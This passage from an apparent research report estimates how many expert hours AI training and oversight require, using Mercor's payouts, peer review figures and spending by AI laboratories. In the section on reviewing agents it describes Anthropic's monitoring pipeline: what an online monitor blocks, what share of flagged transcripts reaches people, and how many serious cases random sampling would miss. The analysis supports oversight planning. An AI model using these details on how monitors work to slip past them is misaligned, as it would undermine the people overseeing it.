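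The experiments are therefore compatible with about 1% to 25% of specialists taking part in a single paid task of a few hours. The share could reach 50% if specialists came to see oversight as a professional duty, as many see refereeing. These figures apply to specialists who are personally invited to do work they are qualified for. In a field where only 60% of specialists have permission to accept, the 25% would fall to 15%.

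No trial has measured the share who would accept sustained work. Some people who would grade for one afternoon would refuse to do it for 30 weeks, which lowers *p*. Others would ignore a $250 job because of the paperwork but consider a $12,000 one, and the surveyed economists who refused legal work because they did not need the money might ignore both. The range of 1% to 25% for a 120-hour contract is a judgement, and its top looks optimistic. For the invented group's 600 active specialists, that range gives 6 to 150 participants and 360 to 9,000 usable hours a year.

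Taking *p* from a one-off task and the hours from a long contract would overstate the total. If half of the 600 each did one five-hour task, they would deliver 1,500 hours. If 5% each did 120 hours on a long contract, they would deliver 3,600. Combining the 50% with the 120 hours gives 36,000, which neither offer would produce.

### A trial for AI oversight

A direct test would start from a list of everyone active in a field, including people in companies, rather than a list of people who have signed up with an AI training platform. Researchers would make each person a real offer, randomly choosing between a single five-hour task and a 30-week contract averaging four hours a week, and between $100 and $200 an hour. They would ask people who declined whether the obstacle was their employer, their visa, a lack of time or an objection to the work.

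Detecting a rise in participation from 5% to 8% would take about 1,060 people per offer, or 4,240 in total. At those rates, if every participant finished, fees would total about $2.8 million, nearly all for the long contracts. The developer would keep the work, so the cost would be less of an obstacle than it would be for a university.

The trial would also need a second stage to separate the effect of pay on whether experts join from its effect on how long they work. After ten weeks, the researchers could give a random half of the contractors who joined at $100 an unannounced raise to $200 and let everyone choose their own hours. Because both halves joined for the same pay, any difference in their hours would be due to the raise. If 5% of invitees accepted, only about 53 people would hold $100 contracts, too few to detect anything but a large effect, so this stage would need more invitations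 at $100.

Graders who did not know the pay rates would score the work, which would include some items with planted errors. Participants would keep time diaries before and during the contract so the researchers could see whether the hours came out of research, patient care or evenings. The researchers would follow everyone for a year, since people who work many hours in the first month could quit in the second.

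## Hours that experts are observed to supply

Several companies already buy expert oversight on a large scale, and their payments can be converted into hours. The best documented is Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023 that places lawyers, doctors, engineers and other professionals as contractors with AI laboratories.

### From payments to hours

The Swedish business site Dagens PS reports that Mercor pays its contractors over $4 million a day. It also reports that they earn $111 an hour on average, citing the company's page for experts. Together, these figures imply about 36,000 hours of work a day. If Mercor pays that much every calendar day, the total is 13.2 million hours a year, or about 6,600 FTE.

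The daily payment is the most certain of these numbers. Mercor reported $4 million on its press page in July 2026 and "$4M+" on its home page in November. The number of days is also fairly clear. In May, when payments were about half as large, two Mercor engineers wrote that the company paid out over $2 million every day and over $14 million a week (Brazeal and Shimozawa, 2026, *When you go from $2 million a month*). Those figures imply a seven-day average, so it is better to multiply the daily payment by 365 than by 250 working days.

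The hourly rate is much less certain. According to Fortune (2026), Mercor's website gave an average of $86 in January. Mercor's press page gave an average of more than $95 in July. Dagens PS reports the $111 figure, and also that Brendan Foody, the chief executive, told Fast Company the rate was about $125. In November, Mercor listed an "average contracted rate" of $90. The figures more likely differ because they cover different groups of contracts than because pay rose and then fell.

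| Average pay | Hours a day | Hours a year, 365 days | FTE | Hours a year, 250 days | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | 44,400 | 16.2 million | 8,100 | 11.1 million | 5,600 |
| $111 | 36,000 | 13.2 million | 6,600 | 9.0 million | 4,500 |
| $125 | 32,000 | 11.7 million | 5,800 | 8.0 million | 4,000 |

The correct rate to divide by is total pay divided by total hours, which these averages may not match. An average across contracts can be quite different. Suppose one contractor works 30 hours at $50 and another works 5 hours at $150. Their average contracted rate is $100, and together they earn $2,250. Dividing their pay by that rate gives 22.5 hours, but they worked 35. If Mercor's best-paid contractors work the fewest hours, the table understates total hours.

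Bonuses have the opposite effect. Brazeal and Shimozawa describe bonuses and payments per task as well as hourly pay. If bonuses made up 10% of the $4 million and the average rate left them out, the true hours would be 10% lower than the table shows.

Mercor's sales provide a rough check on the figure of 13.2 million hours. Foody said the company had gross sales of $250 million in its latest month, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. The investment research firm Sacra puts contractors' share of gross revenue at 60–70%, which would be $150 million to $175 million a month, or $5 million to $6 million a day. At $90 to $111 an hour, that would pay for 16 to 23 million hours a year. The 13.2 million figure may therefore be out of date, though contractors' share of revenue could have fallen as Mercor sold more services to ordinary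 businesses.

These are all annual rates, and Mercor grew too fast in 2026 for any of them to describe the calendar year. Weinberg and Hornstein report gross revenue of $614 million for the first half in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. At Sacra's ratio, contractors received $2.0 million to $2.4 million a day in those months, which fits the engineers' figure for May. Assuming contractors receive $4 million a day in the second half and $111 an hour throughout the year, their hours for 2026 total about 10 million. Most of that work went to the companies this report covers, since about 91% of the first-half revenue came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other AI products build on.

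### Hours per member of the network

Dagens PS reports that Mercor has more than 100,000 doctors, lawyers, engineers and scientists in its network. Spread over 100,000 people, 13.2 million hours is about 130 hours each, close to the 120 hours per participant in the invented example at the start. But Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, claims "more than five million experts in our network getting paid" to train models. Sacra puts the talent pool at over 300,000 and the number of contractors hired to date at 100,000.

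| Who is counted | People | Hours per person a year |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors hired to date | 100,000 | 130 |
| Talent pool | 300,000 | 44 |
| "Experts in our network" | 5 million | 2.6 |

Payments of $4 million a day come to $292 a year for each of five million people, or less than $6 a week, so they cannot all be doing regular paid work. The five million probably includes everyone who has registered or applied. bianet's *Humans in the machine* reports that Mercor publicly claims to accept 1% to 2% of applicants, which would be 50,000 to 100,000 of the five million. That is about the number the company has hired, though the match could be a coincidence.

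Multiplying five million registered people by the 120 hours in the invented example gives 600 million hours a year, about 46 times what Mercor pays for. If another million people registered and clients bought no more work, the total would stay the same and the average per person would fall from 2.6 hours to 2.2.

Past growth also gives little reason to treat sign-ups as a measure of capacity. Mercor had helped evaluate more than 468,000 applicants by February 2025, when its annualised revenue was $75 million, according to Contrary Research. By November 2026 its network was about 11 times that number, but its annualised revenue was 40 times as large. Applicants and network members may not be quite the same group, and the revenue figures may be defined differently, but these differences would have to be very large to account for the gap.

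Paid hours are also below the maximum that specialists would supply, because they depend partly on what clients order, and some contractors would work more if they could. This is compatible with Foody's claim that laboratories want more than Mercor can deliver, since spare copywriters can't do the work of cardiologists.

### Weekly hours and turnover

The May figures give a direct estimate of *h*, the average weekly hours of people who are working. Mercor paid over $14 million a week to more than 30,000 active contractors, or about $467 each. At $90 an hour that is 5.2 hours a week, and at $111 it is 4.2. The company rounded both numbers down, so the estimate could be somewhat too high or too low. If the number of active contractors has stayed near 30,000 while payments doubled, the average is now 8 to 10 hours. If the number of contractors also doubled, the average has not changed.

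Few people work the average number of hours a week. One Mercor listing asks for at least 15 hours a week. If all 30,000 active contractors had worked 15 hours a week at $90 an hour in May, the company would have paid them $40 million a week, nearly three times the actual amount. So most contractors must work far less than that listing requires, and a minority probably works far more. For example, if 3,000 people worked 25 hours a week, they would supply almost half of the hours, and the other 27,000 would average three hours each. Faculty consulting in the 1970s was similar, in that a fifth of the professors supplied most of the time.

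The number of weeks, *w*, is harder to estimate. If all 100,000 people hired to date worked at some point in the past year, with 30,000 active in any one week, they would average about 16 weeks each. If the same 30,000 worked all year, each would work 52 weeks. The actual figure is between these two, because some of the 100,000 left before the year began and others joined partway through it.

Projects can also end without warning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them") follows a former journalist it calls Katya. She joined a Mercor project in which several hundred people wrote example questions, ideal answers and criteria for judging them. The project paused two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled. Her next offer came on a Sunday evening. The induction session was 45 minutes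 after she signed the contract, and she worked until she had to sleep.

A surgeon who operates on Monday mornings or a professor with a nine o'clock lecture could hardly have taken that job. Work that starts and stops at such short notice favours people with few fixed commitments, however many hours it averages.

### Who supplies the hours

The press has interviewed many people of that kind. A Wall Street Journal article on Mint describes Peter Valdes-Dapena, 61, an automotive journalist who lost his job in 2024 after more than 20 years. He now spends 20 to 30 hours a week criticising AI-written news articles. Katie Williams, who trained as a video editor, applied for a job that paid up to $45 an hour and has since spent about six months captioning clips and rating generated videos for various projects. Sara Kubik, a lawyer with her own practice, takes AI training work in slow months.

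Others have a full-time profession. Dagens PS mentions Arshom Foroutan, a physician who earns about as much per hour from Mercor as from medicine, and Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who works for Surge AI. bianet lists a similar mix of people: those facing layoffs, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and full-time employees working in their off-hours.

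Reporters look for interesting stories, so these examples cannot show how common each kind of contractor is. They show that the 6,600 FTE does not come only from the spare time of employed specialists. Someone like Valdes-Dapena, who works 25 hours a week, supplies as much as five professors who each work five. If he found a full-time job, Mercor might lose most of his hours. A recession that put more journalists out of work would increase the supply. An estimate based on today's contractors therefore depends on the job market in their professions.

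Not all of the work needs a specialist. *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026) reports that Mercor's contractors include cooks as well as doctors and lawyers. Pay is a poor guide to which hours need a specialist. The listing that asks for 15 hours a week offers $50 to $200 an hour for tasks involving activities such as visiting museums, running and planning the day. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that recruiters advertise $170 an hour, within the same range, for experts in condensed matter physics.

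The figures on qualifications come from the companies. Labelbox's *An economic report on the human expertise fueling frontier AI* (2025) says that 11% of the contributors to its own AI training network hold a PhD, 33% a master's degree and nearly 47% a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. It does not give the number of contributors, and its percentages are shares of people, not hours. Surge AI has worked with more than 20,000 people with doctorates, according to Gândul's *„Cea mai bine plătită meserie din lume” este pe cale de dispariție*, a Romanian summary of a Bloomberg column. Surge counts its workers in the hundreds of thousands, so people with doctorates are probably a tenth of them or fewer. PYMNTS reports that 30% of the people on Prolific, a British platform for data work, are "experts", but an expert there need not have a doctorate.

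If between 11% and 30% of Mercor's 13.2 million hours come from people with specialist qualifications, they supply 1.4 to 4 million hours a year, or 700 to 2,000 FTE across all fields. The lower end leaves out most physicians and lawyers, who usually have professional degrees instead of PhDs. Mercor also pays more on average than the $50 to $75 an hour that Labelbox reports, which suggests that specialists make up more of its workforce, so the upper end is more plausible for Mercor and the true share could be higher. An independent survey that recorded both degrees and hours would give a much better estimate.

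Foody told the Bloomberg columnist that he plans to increase the number of contractors "by many orders of magnitude". Two orders of magnitude above 30,000 is three million people, nearly three times the number of US residents in NCSES's doctorate survey. Growth on that scale would have to come mostly from people without doctorates or from other countries. According to Fortune, 80% of the contractors the company hired in 2025 were based in the United States.

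Mercor is only one of the buyers. Surge AI has passed $1 billion in revenue, and Scale AI, Turing, Handshake and others also hire specialists. Adding up the companies' networks would count many people more than once. Kubik, for example, has worked for three of them. Adding up paid hours would avoid this, but the other companies publish too little to calculate their hours.

### How many paid hours are usable

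Much of the time that specialists lose in this work is unpaid. Dagens PS describes recurring complaints on Reddit about unpaid tests and interviews that don't lead to work. If every applicant spends 20 minutes on an interview and Mercor accepts 1% to 2% of them, applicants spend a total of 17 to 33 hours for each hire, nearly all of it by people who never get a contract. That is substantial compared with the 130 hours a year that a hired contractor supplies, and it might discourage busy specialists from applying. The 13.2 million total already excludes these hours because Mercor never paid for them, so they should not be subtracted from it.

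The same applies to idle time between projects. A contractor who waits three weeks for new work supplies no paid hours in that time, which lowers *w* and therefore the total hours paid, but does not make the paid hours less useful.

Some unpaid time produces work. bianet interviewed a communications specialist, under the name Victoria, whose client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. If a contractor is paid for two hours on a task that takes three, a calculation from payments misses a third of the labour. Dagens PS also cites a worker who claims to have lost $3,000 for completed work when a platform closed the account over alleged cheating. At $111 an hour, the total would be missing 27 hours. The worker denies cheating, and we can't tell from one complaint how often this happens.

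The usable share, *y*, should exclude only paid hours that did not yield a good judgement. A Mercor spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had caught some contractors using AI to criticise the AI. The client pays for those hours but gets a model's judgement instead of an expert's. Mercor requires time-tracking software partly to prevent this, but such software is better at detecting whether someone is at the keyboard than how hard they are thinking.

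Hours of honest work can also be wasted. Grechuk writes mathematics problems that he is convinced no model will solve for two years, then sees the latest ChatGPT produce an answer in half an hour. If the client wanted a problem the model couldn't solve, the hours he spent on it were wasted, though an easier problem might still be useful for training. Such losses should grow as models improve, because a mathematician must discard more ideas to find one that works. The hours spent on Katya's cancelled project may also have been wasted, unless the client kept the data.

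No company publishes the share of paid hours that end this way. The clinicians' rubrics described at the start of the report had a usable share of 28% or 53%, depending on how one counts. At those shares, 3.7 to 7 million of Mercor's 13.2 million hours would be usable. Among the hours worked by people with specialist qualifications, 0.4 to 2.1 million would be usable, or 200 to 1,050 FTE. These shares come from a single clinical project, which is thin evidence for an entire company, and Mercor's real share could be well outside that range. Even so, the number of usable specialist hours, which is what matters to a developer, could easily be a tenth of the total estimated by dividing payouts by hourly pay.

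### Peer review

Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021) estimated in *A billion-dollar donation* that researchers spent over 100 million hours on peer review for journals in 2020. That is 50,000 FTE, or nearly eight times the hours that Mercor buys.

Nobody records the hours spent on peer review, so Aczel and colleagues estimated the number of reviews from the number of published articles, the share of submissions that journals accept and the number of reviews each manuscript receives. They then multiplied by an average of about six hours per review. At that average, 100 million hours corresponds to roughly 17 million reviews.

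Referees may overstate their time per review, as people tend to do when they describe a usual week. If the true average is five hours, the same reviews took 83 million hours. If instead each review takes as long as referees reported, and the number of reviews has grown by 4% a year since 2020, the total for 2026 is about 127 million hours. The 4% is an assumption, but at any plausible growth rate, experts supply several times as many hours to peer review as to Mercor.

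Peer review is also more consistently specialist work. Editors choose referees for their knowledge of a particular topic, whereas an hour bought from Mercor may be spent captioning a video. But referee reports vary in quality, and some of the effort is duplicated because a manuscript that one journal rejects often goes to new referees at another. The 100 million hours therefore need their own discount for usable work, and there is no reason to expect it to match the discount for AI training.

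The 100 million hours a year that go into peer review come from a very large number of people. Divided by the 7.8 million FTE researchers in UNESCO's old worldwide count, they average about 13 hours a year per FTE, or 15 minutes a week. Mercor gets about ten times as many hours from each person it has hired. Peer review reaches its total because refereeing is a normal part of an academic career and most editors ask for only a few hours at a time, often from people who would turn down a long contract.

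Researchers already supply those hours to journals, so moving them to AI oversight would reduce peer review. If referees moved a tenth of their reviewing time to AI work, developers would gain 10 million hours, most of what Mercor now buys in a year, but journals would lose about 1.7 million reviews. Editors already struggle to get busy referees to agree to review, as the trial at Critical Care Medicine showed.

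## Estimates of the expert hours that frontier models would need

None of the figures so far is a projection of how many expert hours frontier models will need. The closest is from Foody, Mercor's chief executive, who told Fast Company that AI laboratories want three to four times as much expert work as his company can deliver, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* ("How much doctors and lawyers earn from training AI"). However, he gave a ratio rather than a number of hours, and his company sells this work.

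An analyst can estimate the expert hours needed from what laboratories spend on expert data, from the number of items that experts write and grade, or from the amount of models' work that someone ought to check. Each method needs at least one assumption that outsiders can't verify. The estimate also depends on how carefully a developer wants to check its models.

### What laboratories spend

Mercor's contractors earn about $111 an hour on average, and Sacra estimates that they receive 60–70% of the company's gross revenue. If their share is 65%, a laboratory pays about $171 for each hour of work.

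Few laboratories disclose what they spend. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* says that OpenAI forecast spending $500 million on training data in one year and less in later years. Some of that could pay for licensed text, which takes no expert time.

Leaders at Anthropic have discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on reinforcement learning environments, according to Shafaq News' summary of a TechCrunch report. These environments are simulated workplaces, such as copies of websites, in which a model practises tasks. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* notes that environments for computer use require a lot of rote software engineering. Much of the billion would therefore pay programmers rather than physicians or mathematicians.

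The suppliers' revenue covers more of the market. Mercor's latest monthly sales correspond to $3 billion a year, and Surge AI has passed $1 billion. All other suppliers might add another $1 billion, but that figure is a guess. Scale AI alone had revenue above $1.4 billion in 2024, according to SemiAnalysis, but Meta has since absorbed most of the company.

The table divides these amounts by $171. The last column assumes that people with specialist qualifications supply 11% to 30% of the hours, the range used earlier for Mercor.

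| Spending | Amount | All hours | Specialist hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's forecast for training data | $500 million | 2.9 million | 0.3–0.9 million |
| Anthropic's possible spending on environments | $1 billion | 5.9 million | 0.6–1.8 million |
| Scale AI's revenue in 2024 | $1.4 billion | 8.2 million | 0.9–2.5 million |
| All suppliers (assumed total) | $5 billion | 29 million | 3.2–8.8 million |

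The last row is the most useful because it is the only one meant to cover the whole market, but it is also the least certain. If specialists supplied half of the hours, the total would be about 15 million. Higher pay would reduce that total. Mercor advertises up to $250 an hour for doctors, which would cost a laboratory about $385 at the same margin. At that rate, the same budget would buy fewer than half as many hours.

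### Whether demand is three to four times supply

If Foody's ratio held for every supplier, laboratories would want 10 to 35 million specialist hours a year. He has reasons to say that experts are scarce, because the claim encourages them to sign up, helps to justify Mercor's prices and reassures investors that the company can keep growing. The claim may still be true, but relying on it without seeing the orders would be risky.

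Some of the demand may be counted more than once. For example, a laboratory that needs 1,000 hours of work from cardiologists might ask three suppliers for 1,000 hours each, hoping that one can find the people. The suppliers together would then see demand for 3,000 hours.

The ratio also depends on the price. If contractors responded to pay as strongly as the Uber drivers in Boston did, with an elasticity of 1.2, tripling their hours would require raising pay about 2.5-fold, from $111 to $277 an hour. Laboratories would presumably order less at that price. Mercor's published averages for 2026 show no rise of that size, which is surprising if buyers are competing for only a third or a quarter of the hours they want. One explanation is that the shortage is severe in a few specialties and absent in others.

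The unmet demand may also be temporary. Dagens PS reports that Mercor's annualised gross revenue rose from $1 billion to $2 billion in four months. At that pace, the company would deliver three to four times as much work within six to eight months. Part of the unmet demand could be orders for which it is still recruiting.

Purchases are also limited as a measure of need because the estimate of supply and this estimate of demand both rely heavily on Mercor's sales. Since every hour sold is also an hour bought, the two totals would match even if laboratories wanted ten times as many hours.

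### Hours per item

Counting the items that experts produce avoids that circularity. The projects described earlier differ greatly in the time they took per item:

| Item | Expert hours | Who is included |
|---|---|---|
| MRMR question | 0.23 | An annotator and a validator |
| Classroom Final Exam question | 2.1 | All annotators, spread over the questions kept |
| GDPval model output | Over 3 | Three graders |
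| First Proof solution | About 12 | Two or three referees |
| ProfBench task | 10–20 | One person, who writes the task and marks three responses |

Reviewers and rejected work add to these times. Suppose a specialist writes a problem and its rubric in 10 hours and a second expert checks them in 2.5. If the two disagree, a senior reviewer spends an hour settling it. GDPval's graders disagreed 29% of the time, and at that rate each item takes an average of 12.8 hours. If 53% of the finished work is good enough to use, as with the clinicians' rubrics, each usable item takes about 24 paid hours. Review therefore adds 28% to the writing time, and rejected work adds far more.

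The number of items developers need is much harder to estimate. Mehta and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 prompts and measured a clear improvement, which suggests using 1,000 items as a unit. The cases below assume that five developers each buy new items every year in a number of fields, without sharing any items.

| Case | Fields | Items per field | Items for five developers | Hours per item | Hours a year |
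|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 2.1 | 210,000 |
| Middle | 100 | 1,000 | 500,000 | 24 | 12 million |
| High | 100 | 5,000 | 2.5 million | 24 | 60 million |

The low case is far below the 3.2 to 8.8 million specialist hours that laboratories already seem to buy, so it is probably too small. The high case would cost about $10 billion a year, twice the assumed revenue of all suppliers. The middle case would cost about $2 billion, which is affordable but would leave less for other kinds of data than the specialist shares above imply.

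Testing finished models takes less time than writing material to train them. Grading one model on GDPval takes about 2,000 hours. If the five developers together released 30 models a year and ran ten tests of that size on each, the grading would take 600,000 hours a year.

Most human feedback is much quicker than any of this. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026) ("Anthropic accepted chats with bioweapon filters off for 11 months"), a Russian news report on the lapse, says that about 50,000 vetted contractors had 133 million dialogues with models on the company's human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. The headline counts messages instead of dialogues, and a dialogue can contain many messages.

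If the 133 million figure counts dialogues, each of the 50,000 contractors averaged 2,660. At an hour per dialogue, they would all have worked 56 hours a week for eleven months. If they averaged five hours a week, each dialogue took a little over five minutes. Few of these dialogues can have been slow expert items. At 24 hours each, all 133 million would have taken 3.2 billion hours, nearly twice the combined working hours of all employed doctorate holders in NCSES's American survey.

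The middle case needs few slow items by comparison. Its 100,000 items per developer equal about 0.07% of the dialogues Anthropic's platforms would handle in a year at that rate.

### Reviewing what models do

When models work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little direction, someone may need to check what they did even if nobody plans to use it as training data.

About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. If that continued all year, they would work 263 million agent-hours. Reviewing 1% of those would take about 263,000 expert hours if each expert hour covered ten agent-hours, or 2.6 million if it covered one.

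The ratio of expert time to agent time is an assumption, but Anthropic's other figures help show how much review a given ratio would allow. The company analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August. If they all came from those 30,000 agents, each agent made about 45 decisions an hour, or one every 80 seconds. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each decision would need seven and a half minutes per agent-hour, a ratio of about one to eight. A reviewer who spent 80 seconds on each would need the full hour. Ten seconds is enough to notice that an agent has deleted the wrong file, but probably not to find a subtle flaw in an experiment.

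Anthropic's staff review far less than 1% of the agents' work in this way. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes two automated systems that filter the work first. An online monitor checks every action before it happens, and in August it blocked about 21,000 actions, or about one in 47,000. A second system examines the agents' activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of the most serious cases reach a person each week.

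That is 2,600 cases a year. If each took a full working day, the reviews would take 20,800 hours, or about ten full-time jobs. If people instead spent half an hour reading each of the 100,000 flagged transcripts, they would need 2.6 million hours a year. The estimate therefore varies by a factor of 125 depending on how much work is delegated to software.

People also oversee these agents outside the 50 cases. Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, and a person supervises that work, but none of these figures include those hours. All the numbers come from a single company announcement. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* takes its figure of "over 30,000" agents from the same announcement, so the agreement between news reports is not independent confirmation.

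Outside specialists would also be unable to do much of this review, because it requires access to unreleased models and confidential research, which a developer is unlikely to give to a professor with five free hours a week. The reviewers would mostly be employees with experience in software or machine learning.

### A combined range

If five developers each ran as many agents as Anthropic, reviewing 1% of the work would take 1.3 to 13 million hours. The table puts this beside the estimates for expert data:

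| Work | Main assumptions | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Expert data, current purchases | $5 billion at $171 an hour, 11–30% from specialists | 3.2–8.8 million |
| Expert data, from items | 500,000 usable items at 24 hours | 12 million |
| Expert data, with Foody's ratio | Three to four times current purchases | 10–35 million |
| Review of research agents | 1% of agent-hours at five developers | 1.3–13 million |

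The first three rows measure the same work, so adding them together would count it more than once, but agent review is separate. If laboratories bought no more data than now and kept human review of agents at its present low level, they would need about 3 million hours a year, or 1,600 FTE. At the upper end of current purchases, with a full hour of review for each sampled agent-hour, they would need about 22 million hours, or 11,000 FTE. If Foody's ratio is right for the whole industry, the upper figure rises to 48 million hours, or 24,000 FTE.

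These are mostly paid hours, but *H* in the formula counts only usable ones. At the usable shares of 28% and 53% from the clinicians' project, current purchases of 3.2 to 8.8 million hours would yield 0.9 to 4.7 million usable hours. Comparing the paid hours developers need with the usable hours specialists can supply would make any shortage look two to four times as large as it is.

### When output grows faster than review

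The estimate for agents assumes that review grows in proportion to the work. Software companies have already had to decide whether it should. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. It uses data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before adding them to the product.

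| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of pull requests | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of reviewers | 1 | 1.5 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

People reviewed a smaller share of changes than before, but more changes in total. They reviewed about 2.4 times as many changes and commented on about 1.7 times as many, calculated by multiplying volume by coverage. Because there were also 1.5 times as many reviewers, each person commented on only slightly more changes on average. Most of the extra work went into approvals without a comment, which can take seconds.

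The company's output grew 3.1-fold but its careful reviews grew only 1.7-fold, so an estimate that scaled reviews with output would have been too high. Demand for expert review could also grow more slowly than output elsewhere. But the company may have needed more review than it did. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, and no sign of an unusual number of quick bug fixes, but they warn that these measures miss security incidents, hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI, so others may delegate less to automated reviewers.

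It is less clear whether an AI-written change takes longer to review. At this company, changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval or rejection, after allowing for their size. But this is elapsed time, which includes time when nobody was reviewing the change. AI-written changes also drew about 9% more human comments, but no more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises a larger analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. An increase of 10% to 20% in the time per change would matter much less than a threefold rise in the number of changes.

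Open-source projects show a similar drop in coverage where automation is heaviest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examined public repositories for AI research and development. The median amount of code from regular contributors rose by 183% between early 2024 and mid-2026. The share of changes that another person reviewed stayed at about 80% for those without signs of AI use. It was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI use, though this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. Among the most heavily automated contributors, whom the paper calls fleet operators, the share fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

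### Why the need could grow

Like Grechuk, the mathematician who works for Surge AI, other specialists are struggling to write problems that models can't solve. Palazzolo reports in *OpenAI's Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers* that stumping the models has become much harder for specialists in certain fields. Suppose a chemist spends three hours on each idea for a problem. Each successful problem takes six hours if half of the ideas stump the model, and 60 if only one in twenty does. The same number of finished problems could therefore require ten times as many hours.

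A developer could ask for fewer of these problems, but those that still need a human specialist are likely to take longer.

Longer outputs also take more time to judge. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks that models can complete. METR estimated that Anthropic's preview of Claude Mythos could complete tasks of "at least" 16 hours, close to the longest METR could measure. If checking takes a tenth of the time a person would need to do the work, an expert needs six minutes to check a one-hour task and 96 minutes to check a 16-hour one. The fraction might be smaller for long tasks if the final result is easy to test, or larger if an early mistake is hard to find among hours of later work.

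Outside audits would add another kind of work. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors verify developers' claims about the safety and security of their models, using confidential documents, access to the models and interviews with staff. They define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more access, less reliance on the company's own statements and an assessment of the whole company. The two highest are not yet feasible.

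Brundage and colleagues also want continuous monitoring, because a change to a model can make an audit out of date within days or weeks. They want the number of auditors to grow quickly but don't estimate the hours required. If five developers each had 20 full-time auditors, the total would be 200,000 hours a year. This is small compared with the purchases of expert data, but the work needs people who understand AI evaluation, security or governance, and there may be few such people.

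Some of that demand could arrive soon. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to its own employees'. These evaluators may not be available for other oversight, because Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period for anyone who moves between industry and auditing. A security specialist with an AI training contract at one developer might have to give up that contract before auditing the developer. The same 100 hours would then count toward the supply for either task but not both.

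### Why the need could shrink

A training environment with automatic checks, such as a rubric, lets developers reuse an expert's work. If specialists spend 100 hours building one and the model makes 10,000 attempts in it, the expert time comes to 36 seconds per attempt. OpenAI expects to spend less on training data, which is consistent with this saving, although cheaper licences or a different mix of data could also explain it. The saving ends once the model succeeds on nearly every attempt, because the developer then learns little from further attempts and has to build a harder environment.

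AI tools can also help a person review, but the evidence on how much time they save is mixed. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed software developers and tested whether those who used AI for review, or saw more AI comments on the code they reviewed, had less trouble with the volume of reviews. The results do not support the claim that AI review removes the problem. Interviews suggested that teams may adopt the tools because they have too much to review, which would hide some of the benefit in a survey. A randomised trial that recorded reviewing time and missed faults would give much better evidence.

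Choosing what to review can save more time than speeding up each review. A random 1% sample of agents' work is likely to catch common errors but miss rare ones. If agents make the same error 300 times, the chance that at least one instance appears in the sample is about 95%. If they make it once, the chance is 1%. A monitor that reliably picked out suspicious cases would let people find the single error with far less reading.

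Anthropic's monitoring system passes about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts to a person, but the published figures don't show how many serious cases are among the rest. Experts would have to read a sample of them to find out. If they read 300 at random and found nothing serious, they could be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the rest were serious. That could still mean up to about 1,000 serious cases among 100,000 transcripts a week, twenty times the number of transcripts that now reach a person. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would mean reading about 3,000 transcripts, which would take 1,500 hours at half an hour each. Repeating the check every week would take 78,000 hours a year, nearly four times the 20,800 hours estimated above for the cases people already review.

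*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that the main use of scalable oversight is to save human time on each judgement. If that is right, progress on scalable oversight would reduce the hours per item in the estimates above. For example, a programmer looking for a hidden security flaw in a code change would reach the same conclusion sooner.

Faster judgements would reduce total hours only if developers did not respond by checking much more. Suppose a new method cuts the time per judgement from 60 minutes to 20. If the developer then makes twice as many judgements, total hours fall by a third. If it makes four times as many, they rise by a third. An increase is plausible where a shortage of reviewers is holding work back. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck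 at Anthropic. A developer might also use the saved time to look for subtler faults instead of checking more work.

The same essay distinguishes the cost of a judgement from its delay. If an agent has to wait for approval before a risky action, a cheap answer the next morning may be of little use. A specialist who works five hours a week in the evenings could write rubrics for next month's training but could not approve actions in the afternoon. Keeping one qualified reviewer on duty around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or about 4.4 FTE, however few cases arrive.

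## The conversion worked through for physics and mathematics

NCSES's doctorate survey counts 50,050 US residents with an American doctorate in physics. Of these, 43,050 are employed, 550 are unemployed, 5,800 are retired, and 600 are neither working nor looking for work. At 2,000 hours a year each, all 50,050 would nominally supply 100 million hours a year.

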